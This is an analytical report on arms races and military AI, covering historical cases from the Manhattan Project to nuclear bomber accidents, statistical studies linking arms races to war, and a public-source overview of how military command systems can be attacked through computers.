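The United States began its wartime atomic bomb project largely out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. Two chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and several of the scientists who urged the Americans to pursue a bomb were refugees who knew how able their former colleagues in Germany were. The project cost about $2 billion and employed well over 100,000 people.

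Germany was barely competing by then. In early 1942 its army gave up control of the research because it had concluded that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war. American scientists achieved the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in December of that year, and German scientists never achieved one. The Americans did not know for certain that Germany was behind until November 1944, when an intelligence mission following the Allied armies found a leading German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. The papers showed that Germany had no bomb and wasn't close to one.

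Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, left at the end of 1944 when he learned that Germany had abandoned its effort. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and work continued at full speed. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested its first bomb in July and bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

Momentum does not explain all of this. The war with Japan was still going on, and Roosevelt and Churchill had already discussed using the bomb against Japan in September 1944, two months before the discovery in Strasbourg. Some officials were also thinking about the Soviet Union. The case shows that a programme that begins as a race can acquire other purposes, which give it a reason to continue even after the rival is gone.

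Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could be racing towards it against a rival that isn't racing, although the two countries do compete to use AI in their armed forces. But American companies would keep developing more capable models anyway, because AI already has many other uses and the companies compete for customers. The wartime atomic bomb project had one employer, and the President could have ended it with an order. It also had a clear end point, a working bomb, whereas the developers of a successful AI model usually start on the next one.

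The wartime case is also a reason to be cautious about judgements like that of Rendall and colleagues. In 1942 nobody in Washington could have proved that Germany had fallen behind, and proof came only when Allied troops reached the German laboratories.

Secrecy did little to preserve the American nuclear lead. Spies inside the Manhattan Project gave the Soviet Union detailed information, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design. The Soviet Union still needed four years after the war to build reactors and produce enough plutonium. A thief who copies a finished AI model can skip most of the equivalent work, because the expensive training is already done, and needs only enough chips to run the model. If the leader in AI protects its models poorly, its lead could therefore disappear faster than the American nuclear monopoly did.

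### Battleships that could be checked and germs that could not

After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were all planning new and bigger battleships, but they stopped after signing the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy on February 6, 1922. The treaty allowed Britain and the United States to keep 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The five countries scrapped dozens of ships that they had built or begun, and with few exceptions agreed to start no new battleships for ten years.

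The treaty had no inspectors. It worked because a battleship took two or three years to build, in a yard where it was hard to hide, with money that parliaments usually had to approve. Naval attachés and newspapers would notice a new battleship long before it could fight, giving other countries time to start building their own, so cheating would gain a country little. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, this is the favourable case, in which rivals discover cheating before it creates a large lead.

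The five governments also reached the 1922 agreement because they all wanted to save money, and because Britain and Japan knew that the United States could outbuild them if it chose to. Easy checking alone doesn't explain the agreement, since Britain and Germany had failed to agree on limits for the same kind of ship before 1914.

The treaty was also less effective at limiting what was harder to observe. It capped the size of individual cruisers but not their number, so competition shifted to cruisers. Foreign observers could count them but not weigh them, and Japan and Italy built some that were heavier than the rules allowed. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936, after halting battleship construction for well over a decade.

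The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was stricter but achieved less. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it too has no inspectors, and these weapons can be made without anything as large and visible as a shipyard. The fermenters that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a country can destroy a stock quickly and grow a new one later. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union could veto an investigation there.

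The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then enlarged its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise but hid much of the weapons work. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

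Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, later said that he and his colleagues had not believed America's 1969 announcement that it was giving up biological weapons. He may have said this partly to excuse himself. If his account is accurate, the lack of any way to check led the Soviets to race against an American programme that had ended and the Americans to underestimate the Soviet one.

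Military AI resembles biological weapons more than battleships, because its equipment has both civilian and military uses and a developer can delete a forbidden program and restore it from a copy. But the largest AI models require thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are harder to hide than fermenters. The companies that build them also employ many people who publish papers, change jobs and talk to journalists, so a project on the scale of Biopreparat would be hard to keep secret. A small military team that adapts an existing model would be much easier to hide. The contrast between the two treaties therefore suggests that limits on very large computing projects would be more realistic than limits on what soldiers do with the resulting software, though verifying either raises technical problems.

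### Bombers in the air

From around 1960 to 1968, the US Air Force kept some of its B-52 bombers in the air with hydrogen bombs on board. A surprise attack could destroy bombers on the ground within minutes, but those in flight would survive to retaliate. In terms of the "always/never" requirement, the flights made it more likely that the United States could always strike back, but they also raised the risk that a bomb would go off by accident.

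Three crashes showed the cost:

- On January 24, 1961, a B-52 broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. One of them went through several of the steps that lead to an explosion. A government weapons engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969 concluded that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.
- On January 17, 1966, a B-52 collided with its refuelling aircraft above Palomares in Spain. Of its four bombs, one fell into the sea, where the US Navy took almost three months to find and recover it. The conventional explosives in two others went off and scattered plutonium over the countryside.
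- On January 21, 1968, a B-52 with four bombs caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American base in Greenland. The conventional explosives went off here too, and contaminated the ice.

None of the bombs produced a nuclear explosion. That may show that the safety devices worked or that the country was lucky, and at Goldsboro it was probably some of both. When the Goldsboro bomber broke up, the Soviet Union had about four ICBM launchers. It could also attack with bombers and submarines, but it largely lacked the means for the sudden missile strike that most alarmed the Air Force. Because the United States overestimated that threat, it was willing to accept a greater risk of accidents with its own weapons.

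The Air Force kept flying nuclear-armed bombers on alert after the Goldsboro accident. The Pentagon reduced the flights after Palomares and stopped putting nuclear weapons on them after Thule. The accidents probably hastened that decision, but the Pentagon also had much less need for the flights by then, because it had 1,000 missiles in hardened silos and a fleet of missile submarines that the Soviet Union could not easily find.

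The bomber that crashed at Thule was there partly to watch the base's early-warning radar and, if communications failed, report whether it was still standing. The political scientist Scott Sagan has pointed out that a nuclear explosion in the crash could have destroyed both the radar and the bomber. A flight intended as a precaution against error might therefore have led commanders in the United States to mistake an accident for the start of a Soviet attack.

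Commanders who deploy AI face the same imbalance of evidence. They can measure a system's speed and number of users every day, as Hegseth directs in his strategy, but they cannot see the risk of a rare disaster in those figures until one happens. Years without a disaster can look like proof of safety. Rendall and colleagues see the same complacency about nuclear weapons, with governments behaving as if deterrence will always work because there has been no nuclear war so far.

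AI accidents would differ from these crashes in how widely a fault spreads and how visible it is. A faulty switch endangers the area around one bomb, but a fault in a widely used model is present in every copy and could affect many units on the same day. The supplier can also repair every copy quickly, but only after someone finds the fault. The wreckage and plutonium at Palomares and Thule were on Spanish and Danish territory, so the Air Force could not deny that something had gone wrong. Bad advice from a planning program leaves no such physical evidence, so the failure could be easier to miss or deny.

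## Whether arms races lead to war

Britain and Germany went to war five years after the naval scare of 1909, but the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and never fought each other directly. Because outcomes differ from one arms race to another, political scientists have counted them across many cases.

The older theory is deterrence, or "peace through strength". A country that arms can inflict heavier losses on an attacker, so a rival that might have gambled on a quick victory leaves it alone. If both sides arm, neither can expect to win easily and both have a reason to settle. When a war does follow an arms race, supporters of this theory usually blame something else, such as a shift in power between the two countries.

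The rival theory is that arming provokes war. The security dilemma explains how two peaceful states can frighten each other by arming, and the political scientist John Vasquez added the role of domestic politics. In his "steps to war" account, states first quarrel, most often over territory. Arming then deepens their mistrust, strengthens politicians who favour force and leaves fewer peaceful ways to settle the dispute.

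An arms race can also give the side that is falling behind a reason to attack early. Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou describe a case from just before the First World War. After losing to the Greek navy, the Ottoman Empire ordered two dreadnoughts. Greece ordered dreadnoughts too, but they would arrive later, so its prime minister seriously considered a preventive war. The world war broke out first, and Britain seized the Ottoman ships for its own fleet.

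### Four counts of disputes and wars

Most of the statistical studies start from militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Few disputes become wars. Disputes that follow an arms race should become wars more often than other disputes if arming provokes war, and less often if it deters war.

In a 1979 study of 99 disputes involving major powers, Michael Wallace reported that disputes preceded by arms races led to war far more often than other disputes. Paul Diehl redid the analysis in 1983 with his own measure of arms races and found little difference. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the disagreement by combining different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. The table below includes her count for disputes between major powers using Diehl's measure.

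Its last row comes from a newer dataset of 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals (states whose leaders regard each other as enemies). A confrontation counts as a war if at least 1,000 people died. The figures are provisional because the measure of military build-ups is unfinished.

| Count | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
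| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Newer data on rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

In all four counts, disputes that followed an arms race became wars more often than disputes that did not. But in every count except Wallace's, more than 70% of the disputes that followed an arms race ended without war.

### What "significant" means here

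Sample called the link between arms races and war "significant", meaning in statistics that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. Her table is small enough to check by hand.

Of her 257 disputes, 31 became wars, or about 12%. If arms races made no difference, about 12% of the 53 disputes that followed one should have become wars, which is 6.4. The actual number was 14. The same reasoning gives an expected number for each of the four possible outcomes. The usual test squares the gap between the actual and expected numbers, divides it by the expected number and adds up the results:

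| Outcome | Actual | Expected | Gap squared ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, then war | 14 | 6.4 | 9.05 |
| Race, no war | 39 | 46.6 | 1.24 |
| No race, war | 17 | 24.6 | 2.35 |
| No race, no war | 187 | 179.4 | 0.32 |

The total, known as chi-squared, is about 13. If arms races and war were unrelated, the chance of a total at least that high would be about three in 10,000. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if this chance is below one in 20, which for a table like this means a total above 3.84.

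Diehl's table gives a total of 1.06, and chance would produce a total at least that large about 30% of the time. In his data too, disputes that followed an arms race became wars almost twice as often as the others, but only 13 disputes followed a race. The same percentages in a sample four times as large would have given a total of 4.25, which is statistically significant. His study shows that Wallace's result was fragile, but it was too small to rule out an effect like the one Sample found.

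### Why the counts differ

One reason is how Wallace measured arms races. He fitted a smooth curve to each state's arms spending, used it to estimate how fast spending was growing just before the dispute, and multiplied the two states' growth rates. The product can be as high for a one-sided build-up as for a race. It is 100 if both states raise their spending by 10% a year, but also if one raises it by 25% and the other by 4%. Wallace also never published his scores, and his critics could not reproduce them.

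Researchers still disagree about which build-ups to count. According to Nioutsikos and colleagues, one group of scholars found mutual build-ups between Greece and Turkey in 1934–1936 and 1975–1978, while another found none in the two countries' entire history, including the Ottoman period. Yet that history includes four wars and the dreadnought orders that made Greece consider attacking.

Wallace split each world war into pairs of states, so a single war became many cases of an arms race followed by war. These pairs supplied most of his evidence. He even counted the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the war around them had been going on for years. The chi-squared test assumes that the pairs are independent, but they are not, because once Germany had attacked some of its enemies, others were likely to join in.

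This could also matter for Sample's table. Suppose that seven of her 14 wars after a race were parts of one larger war. Counting them once would leave 8 wars in 47 disputes, and the total would fall from 13 to 3.2, just short of significance. This illustration doesn't adjust the wars without a race, though some of those may also overlap. Sample did remove the most disputed pairs from the world wars and reports that her findings barely changed. That addresses the complaint about particular pairs, but the remaining pairs may still depend on each other.

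Sample also questioned how long after a dispute researchers should look for a war. Wallace and Diehl checked only whether the dispute itself became a war. By that rule, the 1911 crisis over Morocco, in which Britain backed France against Germany, would count as a race without a war, although both countries were at war with Germany three years later. Sample found that many of the races they had classed as peaceful were between countries that fought each other within five years. This strengthens the case that arming provokes war, provided that disputes without a race are also followed for five years.

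Wallace's 82% is almost certainly far too high. Judging by the other counts, a dispute between two states that have been racing seems two or three times as likely to become a war as one between two states that have not.

### Wars that never started

Researchers may learn little about deterrence from even a solid difference between disputes, because they count only disputes that have already begun. If two states arm so heavily that neither dares to start a dispute, they never enter the data. Gibler and colleagues say that, because of this flaw, the earlier studies could not separate the effect of arming on escalation from its effect on deterrence.

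Invented numbers show how much this could matter:

| | Pairs of rivals | Disputes | Wars | Wars per 100 disputes | Wars per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 100 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Not racing | 100 | 80 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

The racing pairs fought fewer wars than the other pairs because arming had prevented most of their disputes. A researcher who looked only at disputes would wrongly conclude that arms races make war two and a half times as likely.

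To rule this out, researchers have to follow all pairs of rivals, including those that have no disputes. Nioutsikos and colleagues report that studies of strategic rivals have found arms races strongly associated with the start of disputes as well as with war. This finding counts against the pattern in the invented table, where racing pairs have fewer disputes.

### Whether the race or the rivalry is to blame

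*Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998), a reply to Sample, argued that researchers should find out whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. A spurious link would mean that hostility makes states both arm and fight, and that the weapons themselves add nothing to the risk of war. In that case, a treaty that limited weapons without reducing the hostility would save money but would not lower that risk.

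Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl tested whether arms races lead to war in 2011 and found evidence for part of each view. Arms races cluster in long rivalries, as they would if hostility caused both the arming and the fighting. But in the later phases of those rivalries, an arms race still raised the chance of war. It did not do so in the earlier phases.

That timing fits Vasquez's account, in which mistrust grows step by step until a further build-up becomes dangerous. It also fits a simpler explanation, that governments arm when they expect a war. A build-up late in a bitter rivalry may be preparation for a war that was coming anyway. Even then, it would be a useful warning. Wallace claimed with confidence only that arms races are "at the very least" an early sign that a dispute may escalate, though he added that they "may well" help to cause the escalation.

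Sample's later work gives more support to a separate effect of arming. According to Nioutsikos and colleagues, she found that before 1946 mutual build-ups were associated with escalation to war independently of rivalry. The disagreement is hard to resolve because researchers define rivalry differently. One common method identifies rivals by how often they have disputes, and another by how their leaders see each other. Greece and Turkey have counted as strategic rivals continuously since 1955, so that status cannot explain why they armed quickly in some years but not others.

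In *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, Sample (2002) extended the analysis to disputes of all kinds, including those involving smaller states. Over the whole period she studied, mutual build-ups made escalation more likely between two major powers and between two minor ones, but not between a major and a minor power. After the Second World War, they no longer made escalation more likely between major powers. Territorial disputes were much more likely to escalate than other disputes in almost all circumstances.

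Nuclear weapons are an obvious explanation for the change, but new alliances and the memory of two world wars date from the same period and could also explain it. There have also been very few wars between major powers since 1945, so it is hard to tell from the data what makes them more likely. Suppose 30 disputes between nuclear powers in an arms race had all ended peacefully. The true chance of war in each could still be close to 10%, because at that rate all 30 would end peacefully about one time in 20.

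### Military spending and conflict ten years later

*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, examines whether changes in military spending affect the likelihood of conflict. It uses data on up to 161 countries over 75 years, compares each country with itself at other times and adjusts for worldwide trends. A 12% increase in spending, the average size of a yearly change, had no significant effect on conflict in the short run. Ten years later, conflict was about 2% less likely.

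This is a small effect. Countries in the data were in conflict in 26% of years, so a 2% reduction lowers that figure by about half a percentage point. Most of those conflicts were civil wars and rebellions. Benmelech and Monteiro found that the reduction came entirely from conflicts with rebels and other non-state groups, and they found no discernible effect on conflicts between states.

They also studied pairs of countries and again found no significant effect on direct conflict. They nevertheless claim in their summary that higher spending reduces conflict between states, which holds only if the count includes indirect conflict, such as one country supporting the other's enemies. The analysis of pairs covers at most 61 conflicts. It also adds the two countries' budgets together, so it doesn't distinguish a build-up by one side from a race between both.

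Benmelech and Monteiro argue that their estimates probably understate deterrence, because governments spend more when they expect trouble, which makes spending look more dangerous than it is. That is reasonable for the short run, but over ten years the estimates could overstate deterrence instead. If governments raise spending when danger is unusually high, and danger tends to fade with time, conflict would be less common a decade later even if the spending had no effect.

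The short-run result also depends on the period. In analyses using only data up to a given year before the late 1990s, higher military spending went with more conflict, though the link had been weakening since the 1970s. The paper is therefore some evidence against the claim that any increase in military spending soon leads to fighting, but it provides little evidence about arms races between major powers.

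### Arming that a state needs and arming that harms it

A link between arms races and war would not prove that the states involved should have armed less. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) asks whether a build-up was the best way for a state to achieve security and protect its other vital interests. If the state's situation required the weapons, arming was the right choice even if it provoked a war, because the alternatives were worse. Glaser calls a build-up suboptimal if it suited the state's situation poorly. Such a build-up made the state less safe, and any race that followed made war unnecessarily likely.

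A single arms race can include both necessary and suboptimal arming. Britain needed some of the battleships it ordered in 1909 to stay ahead of Germany. Germany's programme looks suboptimal because it provoked Britain into outbuilding it. A statistical study would record this as one race followed by one war, so it could not show that Britain's arming was much easier to justify than Germany's.

Glaser's distinction is difficult to apply before the outcome is known. Whether a build-up makes a state safer depends on what its rival would have done without it, and that is what people who think arming deters rivals and people who think it provokes them disagree about. A government can always say that its own arming is necessary. The distinction is still useful because applying it requires a government to justify a particular weapon by the particular threat it is meant to counter. Saying that the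 other side is racing is not enough, since matching a rival's purchase may be a poor way to counter it.

### The United States and China

These studies cannot be used to estimate the probability of war between the United States and China. Sample's 26% is the share of past disputes that escalated after a race, not the chance that a race ends in war, and her data include the world wars. The studies also identify races by growth in spending or personnel, which would miss much of the competition in military AI. No study has tested whether that competition leads to war.

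Distance and nuclear weapons both favour peace between the United States and China. Fearon (1997) observes in a draft paper, *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, that states with a common border have been much more likely to fight than states further apart, and that major powers have been at peace with each other in the nuclear age. According to an article on Glaser's work in GW Research (2012), a George Washington University magazine, oceans and nuclear weapons make a state harder to attack, even for a much richer and stronger opponent. The United States and China fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, but China had no nuclear weapons then.

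However, the most dangerous disagreement between the United States and China is over Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. The United States does not claim the island, so this is not a typical territorial dispute, but Sample's finding about territory is still a reason for concern. Distance also protects the two homelands more than it protects Taiwan, which is close to the Chinese coast.

Kempkey and colleagues think that the effect of military AI on great-power war depends partly on whether the new technology favours attack or defence. Most scholars would expect a technology that favours attack to make war more likely. But Fearon found that wars in Europe were less common from 1815 to 1914 than from 1648 to 1789, although attack was stronger in the later period. He argues that a ruler who starts a war risks losing power altogether when armies can win decisively, but risks much less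 when they can only win or lose a border province. However, the two eras differed in many other ways, and he judged the strength of attack from how the wars turned out. His finding is too weak a basis for concluding that AI weapons suited to attack would keep the peace, but the claim that they would make war more likely also has less historical support than its supporters often assume.

The right policy also depends on China's motives, which the statistics cannot show. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) describes the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state, which is to deter it by strengthening one's military advantages. If the state is insecure, the same policy can make it more afraid and more dangerous. China could also be greedy about Taiwan and insecure about its nuclear forces. Weapons that help defend the island would then be wiser than weapons that threaten China's ability to retaliate.

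The most reassuring evidence is that major powers have shown no pattern of escalation since 1945. If nuclear weapons are the reason, this record also depends on each side's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. A state can lose that confidence even if its missiles are intact, if it comes to believe that an enemy could block its warnings or its orders.

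## How military command systems can be attacked through computers

An attacker who breaks into a command system may want to blind its sensors, cut its communications, feed it false information or issue false orders. The difficulty depends partly on the target. Against conventional forces, a short interruption may be enough, because aircraft can slip past an air-defence network that is down for a few minutes. To prevent nuclear retaliation, an attacker would have to disable nearly every link and keep it disabled, since a single submarine that received its order could destroy several cities.

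### Blinding sensors

Blinding one radar is much easier than blinding a whole warning system. An attacker can disable the radar's software, its power supply or the link that carries its reports. But to hide a missile attack on the United States, the attacker would also have to defeat the infrared satellites, which use different equipment. The attacker could instead target the warning centres that combine the sensors' reports, but crews at the radar sites would still see the missiles on their own screens and could report them by telephone.

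Air-defence networks often have less of this protection, and the best-known claim of a successful attack concerns Syria's. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a nearly finished nuclear reactor in Syria, and Syrian air defences failed to stop them. The magazine *Aviation Week* reported that Israel had used technology that could break into air-defence networks. Israel acknowledged the air strike in 2018 but has not confirmed a cyberattack. Other accounts describe ordinary jamming and the bombing of a radar site, which could explain the failure without hacking.

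The American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026, is better documented, but Cyber Command's role in it is also unclear. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Space Command, Cyber Command and other agencies had begun "layering different effects" as US forces approached the coast. President Trump credited the blackout in Caracas to "a certain expertise". *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that Cyber Command may have provided reconnaissance, disruption or both.

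According to DefenseScoop, the New York Times reported that cyber weapons had knocked out power, radar and handheld radios. In written testimony to Congress in April, Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, praised the raid for "layering multiple effects" but did not list them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Wake of Venezuela, Nonkinetic Effects ‘at the Forefront’* reports that many details are still classified.

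Other weapons could account for most of what happened. Janes reports that the force included Growlers, which jam radars and radios, and that US aircraft also used weapons against the air defences. Experts cited in ThreatBeat's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* think the visible physical damage alone could explain the power cuts. CSIS's *Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe* reports that Venezuela had left its air defences undisguised in the open, and attributes the failure of the country's command system to electronic warfare "and possibly cyber". Officials have confirmed that Cyber Command took part, but not that it broke into Venezuela's command networks.

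Sutton's testimony is even less informative about Iran. She mentions the American campaign there only when discussing Iran's own hacking, and she describes no US cyber operation against Iranian command networks. Governments have reason to exaggerate such operations, because doing so may frighten other rivals, but also to hide them, so that the same methods will work again.

### Cutting communications

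Communications are the easiest part of a command system to disrupt temporarily, because messages must leave protected buildings and travel through cables, satellites and radio. The clearest case is the attack on Viasat, an American satellite company whose internet service the Ukrainian military used. On February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion began, intruders used the network's management system to erase part of the memory in tens of thousands of customers' modems. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia that May.

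It is unclear how much the attack hurt Ukraine's military. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first described a huge loss of communications but later said the satellite service had been a backup for the military's landlines, and Ukraine's forces kept fighting. The attack also cut the remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, so the attackers either could not confine it to Ukraine or didn't try to.

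The usual defence, as Ukraine's landlines illustrate, is to have several links that use different technologies. Cortino and Murphy list secure phone lines, undersea cables, satellites and command aircraft among the American nuclear links, in addition to the low-frequency radio that reaches submarines. Knowing how to disable a satellite terminal is little help in attacking a radio transmitter. Two satellite services that ran the same modem software would give much less protection, because one flaw could disable both. Some of the nuclear links rely on commercial infrastructure, and Cortino and Murphy note that experts often question whether the links built to survive an attack would do so.

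A single fault can disrupt control of many weapons at once. On October 23, 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 nuclear missiles, a ninth of the US land-based force, for about 45 minutes. The Air Force blamed a badly seated circuit card in a launch centre and found no sign of an attack. It also said crews in aircraft could still have launched the missiles.

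An intruder who could reproduce the effect of the loose card might also be able to cut off 50 missiles. But the accident does not show that anyone outside the base could have reached that equipment. The airborne crews had a separate route to the missiles, so an attacker who wanted to prevent a launch would have had to block that too.

### Feeding in false information

Feeding a system false information is harder than cutting a link, because the information has to look right to people who know what the system normally shows. Two failures at the warning command NORAD show that a system can display realistic false information. In one, on November 9, 1979, screens there and at other American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a test scenario had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the President's emergency command aircraft, without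 him aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert within minutes.

In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent computer chip put false counts of incoming missiles into NORAD's messages to other command centres. Bomber crews started their engines. The numbers kept changing without any pattern and NORAD's own displays showed no attack, which made the alarm less convincing. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

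Since an accident could put a false attack on those screens, an intruder in the same computers could have done so deliberately. The 1979 data was especially dangerous because it came from a scenario designed to look realistic. The officers recognised the mistake because they could check the sensors without relying on the faulty computers. An intruder might wait for a crisis in which an attack seemed likely, or try to falsify several sources so that they agreed. Falsifying several sources would require much deeper access than either accident involved, but the deception would only have to last for part of a missile's short flight.

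After these failures, NORAD moved its software testing to a separate site and added checks to catch corrupted messages. Such checks work well against accidents but give less protection against an intruder who controls the computer that writes the messages, because that computer can attach a valid check to a false report.

Small falsehoods about conventional forces are easier to plant, because no independent sensors confirm how much fuel a brigade has. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) is a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. It describes tests in which several teams were able to copy, change or delete data in American weapon systems. One team could watch operators' screens in real time and manipulate the system. A commander who plans around an altered map or stock list may not find the error until the operation goes wrong.

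### Issuing false orders

Sending a false order to launch nuclear weapons is the least plausible of the four aims, because an attacker would need more than access to a communication link. American crews compare the codes in a launch order with codes they keep in a locked safe. At a land-based missile launch centre, two officers must agree that the order is genuine and then act together, and a second centre must normally take part. The missiles also require an unlock code, which crews receive only with the order.

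Hacking cannot steal a code from a sealed card in a safe, so an attacker would have to get the codes from another source, such as an insider, and would also need a way to send the message. It would probably be easier to deceive the people who can authorise a launch than to forge their authorisation.

Still, some danger remains. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became an arms control expert, wrote that the Pentagon had once discovered an electronic back door into the radio network that carries launch orders to submarines. According to him, outsiders might have been able to insert a launch order, and the Navy changed how submarine crews confirm orders in response. His account supports both sides of the argument, because the network had a flaw its owners hadn't noticed, but a false order would still have had to pass the crews' own checks before a launch.

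Congress wants such checks to survive modernisation. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, quotes a recent law stating that AI should not compromise the validation of orders or the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying them out. Engineers still have to build systems that meet this policy. Less is publicly known about the equivalent checks in some other nuclear-armed states.

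False orders are more plausible in conventional forces than in nuclear forces, because conventional forces send thousands of routine instructions a day to move supplies or change a radar's settings. Few of these instructions require two people and a sealed code, as nuclear orders do, since such checks would severely slow an army's operations.

### Ways into a command system

An attacker can start with a supplier. GAO points out that American weapons contain commercial and freely available software, along with any flaws in it, and sometimes connect to contractors' networks. The intruders who stole data on 41 million customers of the retailer Target in 2013 first got in through a heating and refrigeration subcontractor. Armed forces can also receive counterfeit parts. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, recommends cyber assessments of supply chains and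 of the facilities that produce military software.

Maintenance gives trusted people and equipment regular access to systems that are otherwise closed. A technician may load an update from a portable drive or connect a diagnostic laptop that has been used elsewhere. If someone has tampered with the update or the laptop, the technician can unknowingly compromise the system. Inspecting every device and requiring a second person to approve changes would reduce this risk but slow repairs.

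Insiders are harder to keep out because they have permission to use the system. GAO distinguishes them from "near-siders", people without permission who can physically reach the equipment, such as visitors touring a warship. In testing, one weapon system kept out remote users but not insiders or near-siders. A two-person rule makes it harder for a disloyal employee to act alone, provided that the second person understands what they are approving.

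Attackers can also disrupt a military through the civilian services it uses, as the Viasat attack showed. A military can protect its own bases and still depend on a commercial satellite, a phone company or the local power grid. Sutton accuses China of placing disruptive software in American critical infrastructure so that it could delay military deployments in a war. She was arguing for stronger US cyber forces, but her concern is reasonable, since troops who receive their orders are still of little use if they can't reach a port.

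Old software is another weakness. According to GAO, the Pentagon paid little attention to the cybersecurity of its weapons until around 2014, so it probably has a whole generation of systems designed without adequate protection. Route Fifty's *DOD systems tougher to crack, but still at risk* (2019) reports that later updates gave testers possible ways into equipment that had seemed safe because it was older than modern networks. Digitizing the nuclear command system could create similar openings, although Hays thinks it could also make the system faster and more resilient.

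### What separation from the internet protects

Keeping a system off the internet protects it from attackers who scan for exposed computers. It also makes an intruder's work harder after a break-in, because malicious software that cannot communicate with its makers has to carry its instructions with it, and the makers may never learn whether it worked.

Separating a system from the internet does not always keep out malicious software that people carry in. Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, could spread on portable drives. Building it took detailed knowledge of the equipment and probably years of work, so the separation may have made the attack slower and more expensive, but did not prevent it.

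A system can also have connections that its owners overlook. GAO lists radio and radar receivers among the possible ways into a weapon, because anything that accepts outside signals could accept a harmful one. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E found that fairly simple cyberattacks by radio critically disrupted missions. A weapon may also be linked to an electrical system that is on the internet.

A breach of one military network can also expose others. When one network trusts users from another, an intruder in the trusted network can enter the other without defeating further defenses. Route Fifty reports that testers moved between command networks in this way. A weapon with no direct internet connection can therefore still be vulnerable, although some program officials told GAO that their weapons were safe because they lacked such a connection.

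### What testers achieved

The best public evidence of weaknesses in American military systems comes from testers whom the Pentagon asks to break into them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017 and found that nearly all the major weapon programmes tested had flaws that could stop the weapons from carrying out their missions. In one test, two people got into a system within an hour and controlled all of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

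The testers often used basic methods and went unnoticed. One team worked undetected for several weeks. Another restarted a system to imitate an attack, but the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. On a third system, the intrusion alarm worked but was always red, so operators had stopped paying attention to it. On another, only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment had been fixed, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again.

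Officials from some programmes objected that the tests were unrealistic because testers received more information and access than an enemy would have. That could make break-ins look quicker than they would be in a real attack. The testers replied that an enemy could spend months or years on the same target, while most tests last a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. For the same reason, it matters less that a password took only nine seconds to get, since an attacker with months to spare can wait several hours for one.

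A more important limitation is that GAO studied weapons still under development. Their makers may have fixed some flaws before delivery, and GAO says its examples don't apply to all weapons. The results also provide little information about the nuclear command system. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* mentions special assessments of that system in fiscal 2019, but the armed forces rarely publish details that would help an attacker.

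In fiscal 2025, DOT&E judged six of 12 systems survivable, meaning able to keep working under attack. It found four others not survivable and two only partly so, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. Over the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems, or 30%, had passed. With only 12 systems in the 2025 group, the improvement could easily be chance. If the true rate were still 30%, at least six would pass about one time in eight. The ratings also cover threats other than hacking, such as missiles and jamming.

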